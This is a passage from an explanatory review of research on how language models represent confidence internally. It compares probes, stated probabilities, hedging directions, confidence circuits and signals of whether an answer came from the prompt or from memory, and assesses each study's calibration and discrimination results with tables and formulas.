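A forecasting model states a probability with every answer, so a probe can be compared directly with the model's words. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained further on forecasting, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. It was overconfident, stating an average probability of about 50% when about 37% of its answers were right.

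The researchers labelled one forecast for each training question as correct or wrong. They trained probes at all 36 layers and at seven points from the start of the reasoning to its end, with three ways of combining activations across tokens. The probe they chose, at layer 21, uses how activations vary together over the whole text. They tested it on 3,020 forecasts for 302 new questions. They seem to have chosen the layer using scores on these same forecasts, which may favour the probe slightly.

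| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.093 | 0.758 |
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |

The probe halved the calibration error of the model's stated confidence but was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Replacing "93%" with "70%" and "75%" with "44%" would also remove most of the error, without changing the order of the forecasts or the AUROC. So the probe may have learned little more than the right scale from its correctness labels. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a well-calibrated confidence that the stated number distorts, but a correction table fitted to past forecasts might have worked as well as the probe. Their main comparison doesn't test this, because it uses only the raw stated numbers.

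In mathematics, they did include a corrected baseline. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 on competition problems, lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.87 for the best score from the model's output. The gap was wider for the original Qwen3-8B, where the probe scored 0.89 and the best output score 0.75.

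The probes also improved sorting in two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI. For GLM-4.5-Air, AUROC was 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for stated probabilities, and the advantage held after the researchers removed cases where a probability had already appeared in the reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the raw advantage was similar but was no longer statistically significant after a comparable check. Forecasting training may have taught the Eternis model to state probabilities that already reflect most of its usable ranking information, so the probe could correct only their scale.

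Much of this confidence forms before the model reasons. A probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. When the researchers made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning first, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Skipping it on questions where the first answer was clear-cut reduced the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

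Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether a similar probe responds to evidence that isn't reflected in the written reasoning. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five points, and in 107 of those the reasoning text changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. When the researchers instead added a fabricated article, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions.

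The paper calls the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong. The paper measures changes in the reasoning by how much the words and characters overlap, which can miss a change in the argument. The stated probabilities are averages of only three runs, so some of the five-point shifts could be due to chance. Still, the stated probability and the internal signal tend to move together, which suggests that they are connected.

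### The case that discrimination is limited

An AUROC of 0.76 is within the range that Yona and colleagues consider too low for a model to avoid errors just by withholding doubtful answers. Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. The confidence scores in their simulation were almost perfectly calibrated, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped, so cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

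The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer about 41, getting 36 right and 5 wrong. Even after losing so many correct answers, it would still get about one in eight of its answers wrong. The loss of correct answers falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that a model's activations often lack the information needed to tell whether its answer is right. Part of their evidence is that probes fail on new datasets and that models give some wrong answers with high confidence. Their survey of AUROC values is weaker support, because it shows how well existing scores work, and a probe could in principle do better. The survey includes semantic entropy, which averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and results from closed models such as GPT-4, whose activations outside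 researchers can't read.

### The case for hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue that models encode more facts than they express. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

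Researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. In every comparison, a linear probe on the model's activations ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the best output-based score did, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

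One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave the candidates these scores:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
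| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although Gemma never wrote one of the correct answers, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar mismatch. When they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

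These results show that a model's usual answer can be a poor guide to what its activations contain. They weaken the argument of Yona and colleagues less than they seem to, because they compare candidate answers to one question, while deciding when to hedge requires comparing answers to different questions. In the Volvo example, the probe gives the correct answer, "Volvo", a score of only 0.080, so a rule that accepted answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all six candidates. Choosing the highest-scoring answer among the 1,000 samples also raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

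### Probes on new datasets

If models have a general signal for correctness, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets in 2024. Most of their probes beat chance on new datasets but rarely beat a simple score based on output probabilities. Those that did were mainly trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

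The 2026 results on how well detectors transfer to new data are mixed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors based on individual neurons in six domains, including law and finance, and found that they performed much worse outside the domain they were trained on. *TriLens* (2026), which measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is at each layer, lost much less performance when moved between four benchmarks. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on conversational questions and on PopQA, where they scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on those datasets.

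Bhandari and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions tend to be longer, a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. To prevent this, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word fits. The added word fits only half of the long answers, so length alone doesn't help the probe.

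| Method | AUROC, same dataset or domain | AUROC, new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, ordinary labels | 0.77 | 0.65 and 0.54 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, "True"/"False" labels | 0.76 | 0.74 and 0.65 |
| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| SAPLMA, as tested in *TriLens* | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| *TriLens* | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The first two rows are for Gemma 2 2B, which benefited most from the new labels. For Llama 3.2 3B the improvement on new datasets was only 0.02 to 0.04, and for Qwen2.5 3B the ordinary labels did slightly better on PopQA. Bhandari and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe could still use answer length. Because it is a small neural network, it could learn that "False" fits long answers and "True" fits short ones.

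Probes do not carry over between models either. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of detector on each of three 8-billion-parameter models, and each detector performed at close to chance on the other two models. This is less telling, since separately trained models need not arrange their activations the same way, but it means each new model needs its own probe.

The evidence suggests that some correctness signal carries over between similar factual tasks. It does not yet show one that works on all tasks, and no result on new factual datasets comes near the 0.95 needed to avoid losing correct answers in the simulation.

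### Hedging without access to the truth

A faithful hedge only has to match the model's own confidence, so it doesn't need a signal of whether the answer is right. A model that would give the same answer 60% of the time only has to detect that figure and choose a matching phrase. Yona and colleagues argue that better training should be able to achieve this, because everything the model needs is internal.

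The semantic entropy probes support this, because they recover much of the model's uncertainty from a single pass, without repeated sampling. For a hedge to reflect that uncertainty, the information must be available when the model writes "is" or "is probably". But the probes are imperfect, and a signal they detect may have no effect on which word the model writes.

Even if a model hedged faithfully, readers would still have to work out which hedged answers were correct. A reader who ignored them all would lose correct answers, much as if the model had withheld them. But hedging lets the reader see those answers and check the ones that matter.

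Confident errors remain hard to detect. Orgad and colleagues trained separate probes to recognise different patterns in a model's repeated answers to a question. The probes for questions with many different answers had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but those for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer scored only 0.59 to 0.67. In the third of questions where the larger Eternis model's first answer was most clear-cut, about 44% of its answers were wrong, though some of those errors reflect how unpredictable events are.

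Yona and colleagues think the only remedy for errors like these is to give the model more knowledge. An agent that was sure the overnight job had failed at its usual time would state that time without a hedge, and this wording would faithfully reflect its confidence. The engineer could learn that the agent had never opened the log only if the agent accurately stated its source.

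## How an internal signal becomes a stated confidence

When a user asks a model how confident it is in an answer it has just given, the model could work out a rating then by going back over the question and answer, or it could retrieve a judgement it had already formed as it finished the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for retrieval, mainly from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Other studies examine why confidence ratings and hedges often fail to match the model's accuracy or uncertainty.

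### From the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a trivia question and its earlier answer, then told it to pick a confidence category, such as "Almost certain", without reasoning first. The ratings were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. The two positions in the prompt that mattered most were the line break directly after the answer and the final colon, after which the model writes its rating.

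Activations at any position depend only on the text up to that point. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so if Gemma represents its confidence at the line break, that representation can't depend on the request.

The steering experiment tested this by adding a high-confidence or low-confidence direction at one position and layer at a time. At the line break, this raised or lowered the ratings, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the last position before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first token. These results suggest that something specific to confidence exists before the final colon. The answers were only a few tokens long, and a check with another model found no hedges in them, so the direction was not simply a trace of hedged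 wording.

Steering can change an output in ways that the model's ordinary activations do not, so the researchers also used patching. In high-confidence trials, they replaced the input representation of every answer token with an average from other trials. This removed the answer's content, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly recovered the ratings, with the largest effect at layer 25, while restoring them at the next token had almost no effect. The line break therefore holds enough information to raise the rating even when the answer tokens are still averaged. In the reverse test, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with averages. This only partly disrupted the ratings, so Gemma normally uses the information at the line break, but information about confidence also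 reaches the rating by other routes.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stores only the content of the answer, say "Hartford", and later layers compute confidence from it. They moved activations at the line break from one trial to another with a different question. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered a high rating, and activations from a high-confidence trial raised a low one. Both effects were larger than the disruption from swaps between trials with similar confidence. These results suggest that the activations also carry information about confidence, because if they held only content, a swap should disrupt the rating by about the same amount whatever the source trial's confidence.

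The researchers blocked attention between positions to trace how information reached the final colon. When the colon could not attend to the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. This rules out the model computing the rating at the colon directly from the answer. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect either, but the information could have reached the colon through the instructions between them, which were more than a hundred tokens long.

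The expected link appeared with a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, at layers 22 to 28. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21%, mainly at layers 30 to 36. This order fits a signal that moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

Each of these blocks left most ratings intact. With the long prompt, the instruction tokens may also do some of the evaluation themselves as well as pass along a stored signal, since they come after the answer and can attend to it. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the dominant pathway in their settings, but not the only one. They found that the line break plays a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Overwriting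 that position in Magistral had little effect, apparently because the reasoning trace held the same information in many places.

### What the stored signal contains

The rating seems to reflect more than how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, well after the layers where intervening at the line break had the most effect. In another comparison in the same paper, activations at the line break explained about 75%, and those at the last position before the answer about 20%. The share evidently depends on the set-up, but the line break explained much more than the alternative in both comparisons.

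The researchers interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings were slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence and token probabilities are separate, incomplete readouts of the same internal state. Probes of activations at the last position before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a confidence score based on token probabilities, and the two predictions were largely independent. The same activations barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59. Stated confidence may have more to do with the model's commitment to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs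 Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that in Gemma 4 31B, activations just after the answer predict whether the model will later keep that answer much better than whether it is right.

### Hedged wording and the model's own uncertainty

Unlike a confidence rating given after an answer, a hedge is part of the answer itself. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the activations that control hedged wording. They asked models factual questions with a prompt that encouraged expressions of doubt, and a judge model scored how much doubt each answer expressed. They averaged the activations at the end of the questions whose answers expressed the most doubt, did the same for those whose answers expressed the least, and called the difference between the two averages the verbal uncertainty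 feature.

Adding this direction made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction taken from TriviaQA also worked on Natural Questions and PopQA, so it is not tied to one set of questions. The doubt in the wording, however, followed the model's own uncertainty only loosely. The correlations below are with semantic entropy:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | Refusals on PopQA |
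|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14% |

Part of the mismatch on PopQA comes from the measure. A model that declines to answer every time expresses a lot of doubt, but its refusals all mean the same thing, so its semantic entropy is low. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this artefact. It can't explain the whole mismatch, because Mistral and the larger Llama refused about equally often but had very different correlations.

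To bring the wording into line, Ji and colleagues detect answers that are likely to be wrong and add the direction with a strength $\alpha$ that depends on the gap between semantic uncertainty (SU) and verbal uncertainty (VU):

$$\alpha = \min\bigl(\max(\text{SU} - \text{VU},\, 0),\, \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

The adjustment can add doubt but never remove it. It cut confident wrong answers by about 30% on average, relative to their original rate. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all questions, averaged over the three datasets:

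| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Much of the reduction came from refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, but hedged wrong answers account for only 3.4 of those points. The other 6.7 are wrong answers the model no longer gave, mostly because it declined to answer. Qwen2.5 7B came closer to the intended result, with hedged wrong answers accounting for 8.5 of its 13.5 points.

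Part of the drop in confident errors did not depend on the verbal uncertainty direction. When the researchers added random vectors to Llama 3.1 8B in the same cases, confident errors still fell from 32.4% to 28.0% on average, over two-fifths of the full reduction. Adding the verbal uncertainty direction reduced errors clearly more, so it does control wording. But an external detector and a separate estimate of semantic uncertainty determined where to add doubt, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own uncertainty controls this direction.

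### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent their chance of being right in one place and draw their stated confidence from another. They trained one probe to predict the share of 50 attempts that were correct, using a prompt that asked the model only to solve a problem. They trained another to predict the model's stated rating, using a prompt that asked it only to rate its chance of solving the problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%.

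Miao and Ungar then compared the two sets of probe weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs to give an accurate rating but fails to use it.

Orthogonal weights do not prove that the two readouts are uncorrelated. If $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the weights for accuracy and stated confidence, the correlation between the probes' outputs is

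$$\text{corr} = \frac{w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_a}\;\sqrt{w_c^\top \Sigma\, w_c}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. Cosine similarity is the same formula without $\Sigma$. The two agree in general only if all the activations vary independently and by the same amount, which real activations don't.

Suppose two of the numbers in a model's activations have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 across questions. The accuracy probe uses only the first, and the confidence probe uses only the second. The probes' weights are at right angles, so their cosine is zero, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.9. Chance would also produce a low cosine, since two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

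Miao and Ungar acknowledge in an appendix that comparing two weight vectors is not enough, so they also compare larger sets of directions. Removing ten directions that predict accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, which is good evidence that the rating does not depend mainly on those directions. But the accuracy and confidence directions were still weakly correlated. Combinations chosen to maximize the correlation mostly had values between 0.23 and 0.36, and the highest was 0.40.

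The result also depends on how the directions are calculated. When Miao and Ungar used differences between group averages instead of probe weights, the cosine reached +0.26 for the prompt that asked only for a rating. For a prompt that asked the model to rate and solve together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the direction for high confidence pointed partly away from the direction for high accuracy. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that activations linked to effort on hard problems inflate the rating.

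That explanation doesn't fit the timing. Under the joint prompt, the model gives its rating before its solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The reversal must therefore come from the different request, or from what the model computes while reading it. It doesn't show what happens when a model works through a problem and then rates its answer, as in the storage experiments on Gemma.

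The confidence direction influences ratings. Miao and Ungar derived a steering vector by asking the model the same questions with eleven different framings, some of which told it to assume it was probably wrong, and contrasting the high and low ratings. On mathematics problems, subtracting this vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average rating from 45% to 18%, and adding it raised the average to 86%. Vectors from base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions. But because the method deliberately cancels out differences between questions, including how hard they are, the vector may mostly capture compliance with an instruction to sound sure or unsure.

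### A circuit that raises confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that raise confidence ratings when an answer is wrong, rather than for a single direction. They had 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that differed only in containing the correct answer instead. In some cases, the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong one.

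The researchers measured the pull towards a high rating just before the model wrote one. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. Their measure subtracts the average logit for a set $L$ of low ratings from the average for a set $H$ of high ones, using the first token of each number:

$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} \text{logit}(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} \text{logit}(c)$$

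$H$ contains six ratings from 70 to 99, and $L$ contains six from 0 to 30. The researchers then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in $D$ when they swapped the answers.

A small part of each network accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen, keeping only the 3,000 most important of about 528,000 connections preserved more than 70% of the difference between the two prompts. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of $D$ across the two models and two of the datasets. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and most of the top ten were the same across datasets.

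In control experiments, the circuit responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct. It also had little in common with the components that recall facts. These models may rate an answer highly partly because they chose it, and they had not chosen the inserted correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues first looked for the circuit only in cases where supplying the truth lowered confidence. When they repeated the search on cases where the truth raised confidence, none of the ten most important components were among the original ten. The same model therefore has other components that can move a rating in the right direction, and the circuit explains one kind of overconfidence rather than how the models arrive at ratings in general.

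### Lower calibration error and the constant guess

Miao and Ungar used their findings to improve calibration, as did Zhao and colleagues, and both teams report large falls in ECE. A model could achieve similar falls by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model A did in the earlier example of twenty questions.

The Brier score can expose this. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use a standard way of splitting it, which holds exactly when every answer in a group has the same rating:

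$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a)$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between each rating and the share of answers with that rating that are correct, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between groups of answers with different ratings. The last term depends only on the overall accuracy $a$. A constant guess of $a$ has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is $a(1-a)$. Ratings beat this constant guess only if their resolution is larger than their reliability error.

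On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence, after rescaling, had a lower expected calibration error (0.037) than agreement among repeated answers (0.070). But agreement had about twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147, compared with 0.171 for stated confidence). A constant guess would have scored 0.202. Some of the advantage over the constant guess reflects differences in difficulty between the pooled datasets, which a model could pick up without judging any single answer.

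Zhao and colleagues steered their models by subtracting the overconfident pattern from the ten most important components. For each model and dataset, the table shows the steering strength with the lowest Brier score. The constant scores are estimates because they are based on approximate accuracies.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Brier after | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
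| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.140 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Natural Questions | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

On PopQA and Natural Questions, the steered ratings were slightly better than a constant guess. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, they were no better for Llama and worse for Qwen. These results use the best of several steering strengths tried on the same questions, which slightly favours the method. Overwriting the components with an average gave Llama its lowest ECE on PopQA, 0.018, but its Brier score was 0.161, about the same as for the constant guess. Most of the improvement in this study therefore came from lowering ratings towards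 the average accuracy.

A simpler way to lower expected calibration error (ECE) is to correct the rating after the model has written it. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from past ratings to the chance of being correct, gave an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA and 0.016 for Qwen on Natural Questions. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their intervention outperforms such methods. The fall in ECE is further evidence that the circuit influences ratings, as they argue, but it does not show that the intervention helps the model recognise its errors.

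Miao and Ungar's two-stage method sets a separate target rating for each question. A probe estimates the chance of a correct answer from the activations at the end of the prompt, and this estimate becomes the target. The method then looks up the steering strength that produces the target rating on average, applies it, and averages 50 steered ratings. This could improve discrimination because the target varies with the probe's estimate.

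Miao and Ungar's Brier scores are not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Miao and Ungar compare each rating with the share of 50 attempts that were correct rather than with a single right or wrong answer. Always guessing the average share would therefore give a Brier score equal to the variance of the shares across questions. If the token probabilities were nearly constant, that variance is roughly their Brier score minus the square of their ECE. For Llama, this gives 0.505 − 0.684² = 0.037.

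| Model, on mathematics problems | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.021 |

For Llama and Mistral, the steered ratings beat a constant guess by more than a third, so they probably separate easy problems from hard ones. For Qwen, the model Miao and Ungar use for their main geometric analysis, the steered ratings did worse than a constant guess.

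The gain for Llama and Mistral comes from the probe, which supplies the target for the steering. A program could skip the steering and print the probe's estimate next to the answer. The probe makes its estimate before the model answers, so the rating depends only on the question.

### How far the accounts agree

The four lines of work differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Main models | What the model does | Where researchers read activations | What they compare with the wording |
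|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Rates an answer it has given | After the answer, and just before the rating | Token probabilities |
| Ji and colleagues | 7B to 70B, instruction-tuned | Answers with or without hedges | End of the question | Semantic entropy |
| Miao and Ungar | 7B to 8B, mostly base models | Rates its chance of solving a problem | End of the prompt | Share of 50 attempts correct |
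| Zhao and colleagues | 3B, instruction-tuned | Rates an answer it has given | Just before the rating | Effect of inserting the correct answer |

The results of Kumaran and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues are fairly compatible. A model could store an evaluation of its answer at the line break, and late components could then raise the rating as the model reads that evaluation out. The evaluation could depend heavily on what the answer is but only a little on whether it is true. But nobody has tested both parts in the same model, and Gemma's ratings were far better calibrated to begin with than those of the 3-billion-parameter models.

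Ji and colleagues, like Miao and Ungar, study other stages. Both use activations from before any answer exists, when interventions on Gemma had no effect on a later rating. The findings are compatible because Miao and Ungar's models had no answer to evaluate when they gave their ratings, and the models in the hedging study had to choose their wording as they wrote. The studies also make different comparisons. Stated confidence may be far from token probabilities and still follow semantic entropy, or follow neither and still predict accuracy.

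Model size may explain some of the mismatch. In the hedging study, the average correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 for the 70B version. This is only one comparison within one model family. But Miao and Ungar tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues' largest had 7 billion, so their findings may not apply to much larger models.

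The prompt matters at least as much. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The pairwise rank correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. But even after giving such a number, the models passed on 27% of the questions. Zhao and colleagues found that six to eight of their ten components stayed the same when they reworded the request, but every version asked for a rating of an answer already given.

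Steering results need the same caution. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering along a direction derived from ratings on a scale of 0 to 9 could move ratings on that scale nearly to either end. This result does not show where the rating normally comes from, so it is compatible with any of these accounts.

None of the experiments on ratings shows how a model chooses an ordinary hedge. In "It was probably Harold Pinter", the model writes "probably" before the name, so it hasn't yet reached the position where Gemma stores its confidence in a finished answer. The hedge must depend on activations from before or during the answer. The verbal uncertainty feature could be involved, since it is present by the end of the question. But the evidence that this feature tracks the model's own uncertainty is much weaker than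 the evidence that it changes the wording.

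## What a model's activations reveal about where information came from

A source phrase can be faithful only if the model's computation differs between answers it read in the prompt and answers it recalled from training. To look for that difference, researchers need examples whose source they know, so they usually give the model a text that contradicts what it learned. If the model's answer matches the text, it probably read the answer there, and if it gives the same answer as it does without the text, it probably recalled it. Researchers then train a probe to predict the source from the activations.

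### Probes trained on contradictions

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, applied this design to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They first had each model complete statements such as "Goodreads is owned by" and treated its answer as what it had learned, whether or not it was true. They then put a false version of the statement before the same prompt, with an answer the model was very unlikely to give unprompted. After "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft", Phi-1.5 still wrote "Amazon", which counts as recall. After a sentence that placed the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Lyon, Llama 3 8B wrote "Lyon", which counts as reading. They discarded answers that matched neither source.

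They trained linear probes at each layer and at several positions in the prompt, and tested them on kinds of fact that were not in the training set. The best probe was 87% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. It was trained on layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, at the end of the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by". Middle layers were generally the most informative. As a control, they also probed the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false answer and so can't carry information about it. Accuracy there was about 50%.

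These accuracies are not very stable. The models mostly copied the text, so the researchers discarded many of those examples to balance the two classes, which left about 2,000. In some cases accuracy varied depending on which examples they kept, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

The probes may also have had an easier cue, the subject's familiarity. The models kept to their own answer more often when the subject was common in the Pile, a large collection of training text, so a probe that detected only familiarity would beat chance. The first-token control doesn't rule this out, because the first token of a long name gives little information about whose name it is.

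### Switching a model between text and memory

Several studies have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it gives the recalled answer or the answer in the text. Attention in each layer consists of many parallel units called heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked heads by their importance for each answer and called the top 5% for the recalled answer "memory heads" and the top 5% for the answer in the text "context heads".

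Whether an attention head is labelled a context head or a memory head depends on the kind of conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identified the four strongest context heads in conflicts made by substituting one answer for another, and two of them acted as memory heads in a second kind of conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards the context or its memory, and that the combined effect of several changes is not always the sum of their separate effects.

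A single direction in the residual stream has worked better. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to follow the statement or to ignore it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this task. Patching attention outputs at layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip its answer from one source to the other. They then searched layer 16 for one direction $u$ that carried the choice, and set the activations' value along it by hand:

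$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

The first two terms remove the component of the activations $h$ along $u$, and the last term replaces it with a fixed value $c$. The model follows the text when $c = 6$ and answers from memory when $c = -6$.

Minder and colleagues count a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer for both settings. The trained model scored 95% with written instructions and 83% with only this direction set and no instructions. The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 73% without having been trained on the task. Similar directions exist in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

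This is good evidence that the direction influences which source a model uses when the two sources disagree. It is weaker evidence about source phrases, because the researchers found the direction by contrasting instructions given before the answer. A model could have such a direction and still have no usable record, after answering, of which source it used. The direction also worked better as a switch between sources when the model could copy the answer from the text than when the text changed only one step of a calculation.

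### When text and memory agree

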